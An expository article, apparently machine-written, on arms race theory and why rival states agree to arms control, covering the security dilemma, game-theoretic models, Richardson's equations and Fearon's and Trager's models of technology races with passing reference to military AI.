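# Racing theory and why rival states agree to arms control, with its bearing on military AI

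## Arms races, arms control and why agreement between rivals needs explaining

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up or improve weapons in response to each other. Arms control is restraint that rivals agree on, formally or tacitly, over the kind, number or use of weapons. The same governments have often done both. Britain and the United States competed in warships from 1916, then signed treaties limiting them in 1922 and 1930. The United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear warheads for decades and negotiated over them for much of that time. Racing theory, Harris's account of arms racing and arms control between competing states, is one of several competing explanations of why states do both. The same question now arises for military AI, which is AI that armed forces develop or use, from software that supports commanders' decisions to autonomous weapons.

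### What counts as a race

In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) counted a progressive peacetime increase in armaments, in quantity or quality, as an arms race only if a rival's own increases drove it. The United States enlarged its navy in the 1880s and 1890s without apparent reference to any other power, so he did not count that as an arms race.

Some scholars set a stricter test. Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which Scharre applies in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), requires both states' military spending to grow abnormally fast, at more than 10 percent a year after inflation, compared with a historical norm of 4 to 5 percent. Few present-day rivalries would meet that test. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), found that in 2025 military spending fell by 7.5 percent in the United States and rose by 7.4 percent in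 China and 5.9 percent in Russia. Yet China's nuclear arsenal doubled between 2020 and 2025, according to an estimate reported by Chatham House (2026), a British foreign-policy institute. A race in one kind of weapon may not show up in total military spending, which is a good reason to keep the wider definition and treat the intensity of a race as a separate question.

### What arms control covers

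The broad sense of arms control dates from around 1960, when Western strategists wanted something more modest than general disarmament. In a definition Perkovich quotes in *No Losers*, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin included "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" meant to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it comes, and cut the political and economic cost of preparing for it.

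The aims can conflict. Larsen and Wirtz (2009) point out in *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* that rivals might sensibly agree to *increase* some weapons if the larger numbers made a crisis less dangerous. That would serve the first aim but work against the third. Advocates of disarmament, by contrast, treat the reduction itself as the goal.

Arms control does not need a treaty, inspectors or a means of enforcement. Larsen and Wirtz count the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–92, a set of informal US-Soviet undertakings, as arms control. They also allow for unilateral steps. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control a contradiction in terms, though its author accepts a one-sided first move meant to draw a response. Restraint that one side imposes by force, such as the disarmament that the United Nations demanded of Iraq in the 1990s, is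 not arms control in this sense, because the parties are not restraining each other.

Agreements also differ in what they restrain:

- **Numbers.** The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed ratios between the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan.
- **Types.** The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers.
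- **Deployment.** The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 tightly restricted the missile defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union could field.
- **Use.** The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war, while leaving states free to keep stocks of it.

### The security dilemma

No authority stands above states to enforce their promises. Starting from this fact, Robert Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that even states with no wish to attack anyone can face a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Private life mostly lacks this problem, since a householder who puts bars on the windows doesn't make the neighbors less safe.

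Britain's navy before the First World War is an example. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping lanes, but that fleet could also raid coasts, stop trade and isolate colonies. Germany built a strong navy too. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring British forces any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German navy was directed against Britain, but thought the British tended to overlook that they could already hold German trade and colonies hostage in any quarrel.

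Making a rival less secure is not obviously bad for a state, because the rival may simply be better deterred, a point Scharre takes up from Charles Glaser. The harm comes when the rival builds up its own arms in response. The first state may then have spent money only to face the same military balance as before, or a worse one. Good intentions offer only limited protection, because leaders cannot bind their successors, and a neighbor that is content today may not be in ten years.

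Scholars disagree about how much actual arms racing this explains. Some states arm because they mean to use the weapons, and trying to reassure them is a mistake. In a later essay, *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis contrasts the war of 1914, which he attributes to threats and insecurity, with that of 1939, which he attributes to British conciliation. A government watching a rival's buildup may not know which of these situations it is in, and the two call for opposite policies.

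### Two games

Game theory can separate two problems that both look like "nobody will disarm first." Suppose that two states, A and B, each choose once between restraint and arming, without knowing the other's choice. In the tables below, each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by arming whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual arming:

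| | B shows restraint | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both arm and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint to everything else, but arms if it expects the other to arm:

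| | B shows restraint | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game is also called a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's. Hunters who hold their positions together will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In Jervis's military version, every state's first choice is for all states to disarm, and its last is to be disarmed among armed neighbors.

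A state that was sure of its rival's restraint would still arm in a prisoner's dilemma, because it would gain by cheating, but it would hold back in a trust dilemma, where only doubt about the rival leads it to arm. Let *p* be the probability that state A assigns to B showing restraint. In the trust dilemma, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding values are 3*p* and 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), so arming is better at every value of *p*. Reassurance alone can therefore solve a trust dilemma, but a prisoner's dilemma requires either a change in the payoffs or an expectation of repeated play, in which cheating now would mean losing cooperation later.

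Even a trust dilemma can be very hard to escape when being caught unarmed would be catastrophic. If A's payoff for restraint alone drops from 1 to −3, A must be more than five-sixths sure that B will hold back before doing the same. Jervis considered the fear of being exploited the strongest force driving the security dilemma, and people can disagree sharply about how bad exploitation would be. When American officials argued over a crash program for the hydrogen bomb, its opponents believed that the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while its supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

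Governments may also overlook one of the four possible outcomes. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It discusses what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did. It concedes that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal for no gain, but it does not consider the possibility that neither would build.

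These tables are simplifications. A 1983 article, *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, calls both games usually inadequate models of the problem. Real governments choose how much to arm as well as whether to, adjust over years, and often face more than one rival. But the games make analysts ask whether a given state most wants mutual restraint or would rather have the weapon to itself, a question that talk of "distrust" tends to blur.

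### The puzzle

Arming is expensive, and much of what each rival builds only offsets what the other builds. The American stockpile grew from about 1,000 nuclear warheads in 1955 to 18,000 in 1960 and 32,000 by 1967. *Arms Control and Arms Race*, which gives these figures, argues that it is very hard to see why a much smaller arsenal would not have deterred a Soviet attack. In January 1967, President Lyndon Johnson warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in a secret letter that Perkovich quotes, that new missile defenses and the weapons to penetrate them would bring both countries colossal costs without making either much safer.

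Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals that can foresee the result of an arms race don't skip it, much as scholars ask why states fight wars when they could negotiate. A state arms to strengthen its bargaining position in disputes, but the two sides could in principle negotiate now the settlement that the race would eventually produce, and divide the savings. The sums involved are large, as SIPRI put world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5 percent of global output, after eleven straight years of growth.

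Yet arms control agreements between rivals are rare. Huntington listed thirteen arms races between 1840 and the 1950s. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his article in 1987, its editors added a table of how each race had ended, drawing on the judgments of Charles Fairbanks and others. In that table, five races ended in war, four petered out, three ended through arms control, and the US-Soviet race was still running. The count of three may overstate the success of arms control, because two of those races ended through the same Washington treaty, and one of the two, between Japan and the United States, resumed in 1934 and ended in war. Perkovich notes that of today's nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States and Russia have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals.

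Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals can fail to agree on arms control because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military weaknesses. They find the obvious explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect.

It is odd that rivals agree to arms control at all, because an agreement leaves a state's safety partly in the hands of a likely enemy. Larsen and Wirtz note that the state may have to hold fewer weapons than it would need on a strict assessment of the threat and open sensitive sites to foreign inspection. If it catches the other side cheating, it must decide for itself how to respond, with no court to help. A cautious government might well conclude that it is better off providing for its own security.

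But some governments have signed anyway, including rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the ABM Treaty in 1972, during the Cold War. Jervis mentions that even in the Second World War, the belligerents refrained from using poison gas. According to Jervis, the fundamental postulate of the early arms control literature was that hostile states almost always share important interests in military policy, where one would expect their conflict to be sharpest. This idea was almost disreputable in the United States in the 1950s. Shared interests explain how agreement is possible. But if nearly every pair of rivals has them, they cannot explain why only a few pairs reach agreement, or why agreement tends to come late. *Racing Towards Risk* (2025), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, allows that nuclear races may lead states to accept arms control, but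 only after enormous expenditure.

New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, reached the end of its five-year extension in February 2026. Chatham House reports that some experts now doubt that formal control of nuclear weapons is feasible, and some strategists doubt that it is desirable.

There are four competing explanations of when and why rivals agree to arms control. The first, racing theory, describes the conditions under which competing states race or reach agreement. A second view, closest to Schelling and Halperin, is that rivals agree because both gain stability and save money. A third, which Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) discusses under the heading of advantage, is that states use arms control to compete, with each side trying to restrict the weapons that favor its rival. The fourth, held by skeptics, is that agreements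 change little because states sign them only once relations have improved or when nobody much wants the weapons in question.

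## Racing theory: when competing states race and when they agree

Harris does not seem to have set out racing theory in any publicly available text, so the conditions for racing and agreement below come from formal models by other scholars. There is little theory on this subject in general. Bonin (2015), in *Balance of Force, Balance of Mind*, a doctoral dissertation on nuclear rivalry, complained that political science had no strong theoretical basis for explaining why rivals accept limits on their ability to wage war, even though they keep negotiating such limits. Most of the models address how hard two states will compete. Their implications for arms control often have to be inferred, and the models don't all support the same conclusion.

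### Reaction without choice

In 1919 the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race with a pair of equations:

dx/dt = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

dy/dt = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the arms levels of states X and Y, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons, while *a* and *b* measure how strongly the expense and unpopularity of its own weapons hold each state back. The terms *g* and *h* stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm even against an unarmed rival.

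The race comes to rest when both speeds are zero, which happens at *x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*ah* + *lg*)/(*ab* − *kl*). Arms levels settle there only if *ab* is greater than *kl*. If X acquires one extra unit of arms for some outside reason, the level at which Y would come to rest rises by *l*/*b*, which in turn raises X's resting level by (*k*/*a*) × (*l*/*b*). If *kl* is smaller than *ab*, each full exchange of reactions is smaller than the one before and the disturbance dies out, whereas a larger *kl* makes each exchange bigger than the last.

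Suppose two identical states start with no weapons, with *a* = *b* = 1 and *g* = *h* = 1. If *k* = *l* = 0.5, both climb toward an arms level of 2, where the push to arm (0.5 × 2 + 1) equals the resistance at home (2). If *k* = *l* = 1.2, the push always exceeds the resistance, so their arms levels never settle.

| Time | Each state's arms if *k* = *l* = 0.5 | Each state's arms if *k* = *l* = 1.2 |
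|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 268 |

Both columns have the same grievances and domestic resistance and differ only in the strength of the reaction, so two states with modest quarrels can still end up in a runaway race.

A race that settles may still be expensive. If X reacts very strongly (*k* = 2) and Y weakly (*l* = 0.4), with the other values unchanged, arms levels settle because 2 × 0.4 is less than 1. But they settle at 15 for X and 7 for Y, compared with 2 each in the first example.

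This model comes closest to supporting arms control when *g* and *h* are negative, which represents goodwill. Suppose that both states react strongly (*k* = *l* = 1.2) but *g* = *h* = −1. As long as their arms levels are equal, each state's level *x* changes at a rate of 0.2*x* − 1. Below a level of 5 this rate is negative and both states disarm completely, while above 5 it is positive and both arm without limit. Two governments that agreed to cut from 6 to 4 would therefore go on disarming with no further agreement, but if they cut only to 5.5, they would start arming again. So a cut that looks large by the standards of past negotiations may still be too small to have a lasting effect, at least between states this sensitive to each other's weapons.

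But nobody in the model can decide on such a cut. In *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) raises this objection against the whole Richardson tradition, in which states react automatically and never choose how much to arm or whether to attack.

The coefficients also probably change during a race. UNIDIR argues that arms races sustain or intensify enmity between rivals. Richardson's *g* and *h* would then grow as the race went on, and the level at which it was supposed to settle would keep rising.

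It is also hard to say how strong the reactions have been in practice. During the Cold War, a popular explanation of the American buildup was that US planners always overestimated future Soviet forces, and then built for something worse than even their estimate. The strategist Wohlstetter (1974) denied this. After the "missile gap", the period around 1960 when Americans feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, US forecasts of Soviet offensive forces were too low. This removes one reason for thinking that American planners overreacted to Soviet forces, though it doesn't show that they ignored Soviet weapons.

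### States that choose

Fearon also criticizes the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the usual replacement for Richardson's equations after the Second World War. Every round repeats the same game, so weapons never accumulate, and neither player can use them. Fearon wanted a model in which states choose whether to build in each period, their weapons accumulate, and either state can attack at any time. As of 2011, he knew of no existing model with all three features.

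In the simplest version, two equal states receive the same income each period. Each decides whether to spend part of it on one unit of arms, which lasts forever. Each then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many weapons as the defender, and the winner takes over the loser for good. A state that attacks with fewer loses everything.

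Both states build at first if conquest is worth enough compared with the cost of weapons and both care enough about the future. They stop as soon as neither could win by building one more unit while the other built none. If each has *a* units, this happens when *a* + 1 is less than *ma*, so each stops at the smallest whole number of units above 1/(*m* − 1). The table applies this formula to several values of *m*. The last column is based on a unit costing a fifth of a period's income and each state valuing next period's income at 90 percent of this period's.

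| Ratio of forces an attacker needs | Units each state builds before stopping | Average share of income spent on arms (discounted) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 to 1 | 2 | 3.8% |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 | 5.4% |
| 1.2 to 1 | 6 | 9.4% |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 | 13.7% |
| 1 to 1 (limiting case) | Never stops | 20.0% |

The race stops at strategic stability, where neither side gains by attacking or by building more. The states can reach this point without a treaty, but they still pay for the buildup, and they pay more when attacking is easier.

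An agreement could let both states stop earlier, but a simple cap below the stable level would fail because either state could build one more unit and win. The "one unit" in the model also represents how much a state can build before its rival notices and responds. Suppose an attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's forces, so that the race normally stops at 3 units each. If inspections halved the amount that either state could build undetected, both could safely stop at 1.5. On this account, an arms control treaty helps mainly by making a sudden buildup slower or easier to see, and its numerical limit matters less. By the same reasoning, agreement should be easier for weapons that take years to build in plain view, like battleships, than for something like software, which a state can copy in hours.

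Fearon then relaxes the assumption that a given ratio of forces guarantees victory, and lets the chance of winning vary smoothly with the balance of forces. The stable level of arms is higher if the states value conquest more, if war harms them less, if the technology favors attack, or if they are worse at detecting each other's buildups. If reaching that level takes long enough and is expensive enough, both states may prefer fighting immediately, with an even chance of winning, to paying for the race. An arms race is then the better of the two available outcomes, so a proposal to prevent one needs to consider what the rivals would do instead.

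The states may also want different things. Fearon considers a "greedy" state, which values conquest for its own sake, facing a "security seeker", which doesn't. The security seeker wants enough weapons to deter an attack. The greedy state gains nothing from a large army it never uses, so it would rather not build if the security seeker will. Each would do worse by being predictable, so in equilibrium each builds with some probability. If only the security seeker builds, the race ends peacefully. If only the greedy state builds, it attacks or extorts concessions. If both build, they continue arming toward a stable level. On average the security seeker arms more than the greedy state, so inferring a state's intentions from the size of its arsenal can mislead. Fearon's results suggest that war would not be very likely in this case.

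The model's main weakness is its assumption that each state knows what the other wants and sees what it has built after each round. Much of real arms control consists of arguments about these two things. Fearon treats private information only briefly, as an extension. The model also leaves out negotiation. Restraint begins when both sides stop building, and by then a treaty could only record what each would do anyway, which is close to what skeptics believe about most treaties.

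In Fearon's basic model, states do better the larger the defender's advantage is. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, also let two states choose arms levels and decide whether to attack, but find that welfare follows a U-shape as attack becomes easier. Welfare is highest when defense has a large advantage, since a few weapons are then enough to deter an attack. It falls as attack becomes easier, but eventually rises again. If this is right, a treaty that only partly reduced a strong offensive advantage could leave both states worse off. Whether it would depends on how the particular weapon shifts the balance, and strategists often disagree about this even after the weapon has been used in war.

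### Leaders and laggards

The examples so far have mostly assumed equal rivals, but few rivals are equal. Fearon's formulas also cover cases where one state is ahead. In the next table, state A has 5 units of arms and state B has from 5 down to 2. An attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's forces, and conquest would raise the winner's income by half. The other numbers are the same as before.

| B's arms (A has 5) | Chance that A builds | Chance that B builds | Chance that A attacks this period |
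|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 95.6% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 97.7% | 4.4% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

When B has 4 units, A needs 6 to win. A has 5, so it would win by building one more while B built nothing. B therefore almost always builds, which leaves A little reason to build, and B catches up.

When B has 3, A already has enough to win unless B builds this period. A can insure against that by building too, since 6 against 4 would still be enough. B expects this and usually saves its money, because one more unit would almost certainly not help. When B has only 2, nothing it builds in a single period can stop A from winning.

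One unit of arms makes the difference here between almost certain peace and almost certain war. The sharpness of the jump owes a lot to the assumption that a fixed ratio guarantees victory, and real generals are never that sure of winning. I would not expect real rivals to behave this predictably—

though the broad pattern, in which a small gap invites catching up and a large one invites coercion, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

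In Fearon's model, equal states reach these positions only if something goes wrong, such as a secret program or an unexpected technical leap. Fearon finds that the earlier in the race this happens, the greater the risk of war, because one extra unit gives a state twice its rival's forces when the rival has one, but only a tenth more when the rival has ten. If one state can build faster than the other, both may build steadily at first, and the risk of war appears only later.

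Fearon's leader can attack or wait, but cannot make an offer. *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary draft, studies an offer in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its technology and the laggard gives up racing in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes and inspects them to check that they are not diverting it to weapons.

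Sharing technology with a rival can secure an agreement where money can't, because the leader can later stop paying. A laggard that has given up racing falls further behind every year, until it can no longer threaten to start again and the leader has no reason to keep its promise. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the money and races. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal, so the threat that made the leader negotiate remains after the agreement.

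Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of coming first are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A calculation much simpler than their model shows how both limits can arise. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100, losing it is worth nothing, and racing subtracts 4 from each side's total. The leader can offer the laggard one package of technology, which would be worth 25 to the laggard and leave the leader with 75.

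| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Leader's payoff: race / share | Laggard's payoff: race / accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86 / 75 | 6 / 25 | Leader refuses |
| 25% | 71 / 75 | 21 / 25 | Both agree |
| 40% | 56 / 75 | 36 / 25 | Laggard refuses |

A leader that is far ahead will refuse to agree because it would give away more than it stands to lose by racing, and a laggard that has nearly caught up will refuse because it can expect to win more by racing. With these numbers, both sides agree only if the laggard's chance of winning is between 21 and 29 percent. If racing cost each side 10, the range would widen to between 15 and 35 percent, so agreement gets easier as the costs of racing rise relative to the prize.

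The range of gaps at which both sides would agree is narrow because the leader offers a fixed package. If the leader could freely adjust the size of its offer, and both sides could rely on the deal, some offer would suit both at any gap. Whether agreement is limited to that range in a real case therefore depends on how finely the technology can be divided and on what each side could do with it afterwards. A reactor design for producing electricity is fairly easy to separate from a bomb. Many military technologies have no harmless portion to share, so the leader may have nothing it could safely offer the laggard in a pact of this kind.

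Tobias Risse's work on rivalry and arms control provides some outside evidence on the upper limit. According to PRC Prague, a peace research center, Risse finds that states other than the major powers are less inclined to support arms control when they face a stronger rival. That fits the idea that a wide gap discourages agreement, although in Stafford and Trager's account the leader could just as well be the one to refuse. The finding also concerns support for arms control in general, which is a looser test of the idea than a bargain between two particular competitors.

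Stafford and Trager add that a technology-sharing pact does not require perfect monitoring. Coe and Vaynman are less hopeful, treating monitoring as the main obstacle, but the two claims are compatible. A pact can survive some cheating if the cheater gains only a small advantage before the other side finds out, and the laggard's ability to resume the race limits that advantage. But a lower standard of proof helps only if the inspections needed to meet it also reveal less.

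### Decisiveness, information and danger

Races differ in decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning. In a formula economists often use for contests, a state with capability *x* beats a rival with capability *y* with probability *x*^*d*/(*x*^*d* + *y*^*d*), where a higher *d* means a more decisive race. A state that is 10 percent ahead then wins 52 percent of the time if *d* is 1, 72 percent if *d* is 10, and 99 percent if *d* is 50. Fearon's force ratio *m* is a similar measure, but it runs in the opposite direction. When *m* is close to 1, a slight superiority is enough for conquest, and buildups are longest.

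*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies races in which a state can improve its chances of winning by neglecting safety, at the risk of a disaster. It finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. A state has reason to take large risks for a slight edge if that edge is likely to win it the race.

They also compare races where capabilities are unknown, where each state knows only its own, and where both states' capabilities are public. When capabilities are public, rivals may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and both cut safety drastically to win. On balance, public information is less risky than private information, except when the race is highly decisive.

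That exception is awkward for arms control, because it means that openness about military programs could do harm when two states are neck and neck in a decisive race. Diplomats often recommend such openness as a modest first step for rivals who are not ready to accept limits, assuming that it is at least harmless. But the result concerns how recklessly states race, not whether they would agree to stop. Discovering that they are level might also persuade both governments that neither will win easily, and lead them to negotiate. The model cannot show which effect would be stronger.

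Whatever the states know, the race is more dangerous the more safety depends on the eventual loser's conduct relative to the winner's. The laggard's behavior therefore matters even if the laggard has little chance of winning. *International Races for Risky Technologies*, another preliminary draft from 2022, examines when a laggard will gamble.

According to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), if the rivals are moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard pursues a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. If the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, the laggard cuts corners to try to get ahead, and catching up reduces the risk to both.

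This complicates the case for sharing technology. If the rivals are bitter and the gap between them is modest, helping the laggard catch up could make both safer, because the laggard would no longer need to gamble. If they are on better terms, the same help could lead the laggard to start using the dangerous technology sooner. A government considering a pact to share technology would have to judge how hostile its rival is, which the security dilemma makes hard to know.

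Making the technology safer is not a reliable substitute for agreement either. The same draft finds that when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, safety improvements may lead them to take more risks, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Similarly, some drivers brake later because their cars have better brakes.

### A third state

All of these models have two competitors. In Richardson's equations, adding a third can turn a stable level of arms into unending growth. In the earlier stable example, with *a* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and *g* = 1, two states stop at 2 units each. If a third identical state joins, each reacts to the weapons of both the others. When all three are level, the push to arm is 0.5 × 2*x* + 1 and the resistance is *x*, so each state's arms grow at a constant speed of 1 and never settle. Each has 20 units after 20 periods, although none has become more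 hostile or more sensitive to a given rival's weapons.

Three identical rivals are an extreme case, since allies don't normally arm against each other. But states outside a rivalry can still upset it. Seitz and Ji argue in *When Competition Becomes Contagious* (2025) that better missile defenses and new conventional counterforce weapons (non-nuclear weapons that can destroy an enemy's nuclear forces) allow states without nuclear weapons to affect the nuclear balance directly. A race between two states can then produce weapons that threaten a third state's arsenal. An American ally in Asia might buy long-range missiles to deter one neighbor and also put some of China's nuclear launchers at risk. China could respond by building more launchers, which the United States would notice. A treaty that limited only American and Chinese forces would not cover the missiles that prompted China's buildup,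 and the ally might have good reasons for refusing to join.

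## The view that rivals agree because both gain stability and save money

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the classic case for arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). According to Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, they started from the premise that the United States and the Soviet Union shared an overriding interest in preventing all-out nuclear war, no matter how much their ideologies differed, because both were vulnerable to nuclear attack. The two countries could act on that interest through treaties, or through informal restraint that each side kept up as long as the other did.

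### A common interest between enemies

Schelling and Halperin worried most about a war that neither side had planned. If both sides' missiles are easy to destroy on the ground, each side gains by firing first in a crisis and knows that the other has the same incentive. Gallagher reports that they thought the risk depended more on such technical features than on the size of the arsenals or who was ahead. They therefore wanted both sides to have forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, with reliable communications to control them.

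A state that wants stability can want its enemy's weapons to be better protected. Jervis recalls that around 1960 some American defense analysts thought both countries would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. A Soviet leader who expected enough missiles to survive could wait in a crisis, which made a panicked first strike on the United States less likely. But the United States would lose some of its power to coerce the Soviet Union, which might then feel freer to cause trouble elsewhere.

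The argument that agreement saves money is similar. Once a state can retaliate after any attack, more weapons add little to its safety, so both sides could save money by building no more. But saving money can conflict with stability. Missile submarines and hardened silos cost more than missiles parked in the open, so a government may have to choose between a cheap force and a stable one.

Agreement depends less on friendship than on how badly a state would suffer if the other side cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could be relaxed about minor upheavals in Europe because it was an island and could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear, while Austria had strong neighbors on several sides and had to be more wary. Jervis thinks cooperation is easiest when being cheated would do a state little harm but a general breakdown would do it great harm. Nuclear forces that can survive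 an attack come close to meeting both conditions. A country with 1,000 protected warheads is in little extra danger if its rival secretly builds another 100, but it would still lose heavily from a war.

When both rivals fear war, each can also exploit the other's fear. In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and each wants the other to swerve, but a collision is the worst outcome for both. A government that can convince its rival that it won't back down may then extract concessions. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, points out that repeated encounters can make this worse, because a driver may refuse to swerve today to build a reputation that will help in later ones. The shared interest that Schelling and Halperin identified could therefore lead to brinkmanship as well as restraint, depending partly on how the rivals expect to deal with each other afterwards.

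### Why repeated dealings make restraint rational

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, both sides arm. But governments set military budgets every year, and a state that breaks an agreement this year can expect its rival to respond the next. Suppose each side holds back until the other arms, and then arms permanently. Let T be the payoff for cheating while the other side holds back, R the payoff for mutual restraint and P the payoff for mutual arming. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with the present one.

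Permanent restraint is worth R + *d*R + *d*²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − *d*). A cheat gets T once and P in every later round, a total of T + *d*P/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

*d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A government with a *d* of 0.6 gets 7.5 from restraint and 6.5 from cheating, so it keeps the agreement. If *d* is 0.4, the totals are 5 and about 5.7, so it cheats.

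The threshold falls as mutual arming becomes worse for both sides. If mutual arming is worth 0 instead of 1, a *d* of 0.4 is enough. This is one form of the old argument that the cost and danger of nuclear weapons could make enemies cooperate. Repetition also helps in a trust dilemma, because a record of restraint gives each side a reason to expect more restraint.

A well-known objection is that if both sides know which round will be the last, neither has any reason to hold back in it. Restraint in the second-to-last round then earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Oye gives this objection little weight because governments rarely know when their dealings will end. Individual leaders sometimes do, though, and Oye suggests that a leader in a final term is likely to care less about the future than one who hopes for re-election.

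### Slow detection and fast-moving technology

The threshold is 0.5 only if the other side discovers cheating after one round. If discovery takes three rounds, the cheating state collects 5 three times before the race resumes. Restraint then holds only if *d*³ is at least 0.5, so *d* must be at least about 0.79.

| Rounds before the other side detects cheating | Lowest *d* at which restraint holds |
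|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

Fast-moving technology makes the test harder to pass because a cheat can gain more during the same delay before detection. If cheating were worth 20 a round instead of 5, and still took three rounds to detect, *d* would have to be about 0.96. Shorter rounds alone don't explain this, because a government will also discount each round less if it lasts a month instead of a year.

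The weight a government puts on the future, *d*, also depends on the chance that the agreement will stay relevant. Suppose a government values next year at 95 percent of this year, but sees only an 80 percent chance each year that the treaty will keep covering the weapons that matter. Its *d* is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. It would keep the agreement if cheating were detected after one year, but not if detection took three.

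More seriously, the formula assumes that the victim of cheating can resume the old race on the same terms. Oye notes that this usually holds for military budgets, because next year's options will look much like this year's, whereas a surprise attack may change everything that follows. If three years of secret work on a new technology could give one side a lasting lead, the other side's threat to resume the race would come too late. The game would then be close to a single round, in which both sides arm.

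Governments can make the test easier by inspecting more often or by dividing an agreement into small steps. If each side has to scrap 500 missiles at once, a side that cheats gains a lead of 500. If each scraps 50 a year for ten years and checks annually, the cheat gains only 50 before the other side stops. Jervis also thinks that small steps help because the gain from any one violation is slight compared with the benefit of continuing to cooperate. They help less if the worry is secret research, which is hard to cut back in equal stages.

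### Unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation

Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, compare three ways a state can seek cooperation with a rival. It can act unilaterally, changing its own forces whatever the rival does. It can bargain tacitly, limiting its forces and keeping to those limits only if the rival reciprocates. Or it can negotiate an explicit agreement. They find no single best strategy, because the result depends on what each side wants and how well it can read the other's behavior.

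In a trust dilemma, a unilateral cut may be enough to reassure the rival, but in a prisoner's dilemma each state's restraint has to depend on the other's, through a tacit understanding or a treaty. If a state prefers an arms race to mutual restraint, a situation game theorists call deadlock, then unilateral cuts, tacit understandings and treaties will all fail unless its preferences change.

Even a unilateral step that looks harmless can lead a rival to want more weapons. Downs and colleagues consider a state that builds defenses, making each of its rival's weapons 10 percent less effective. The rival now needs more weapons for the same destructive power, so that power costs more. Suppose it had 1,000 missiles. If it cuts its demand for destructive power in proportion to the higher price, it will still want 1,000. It will want about 1,050 if its demand is only half as sensitive to price,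 and about 950 if its demand is one and a half times as sensitive. Whether defenses slow the race therefore depends on how much the rival wants to be able to hit its targets.

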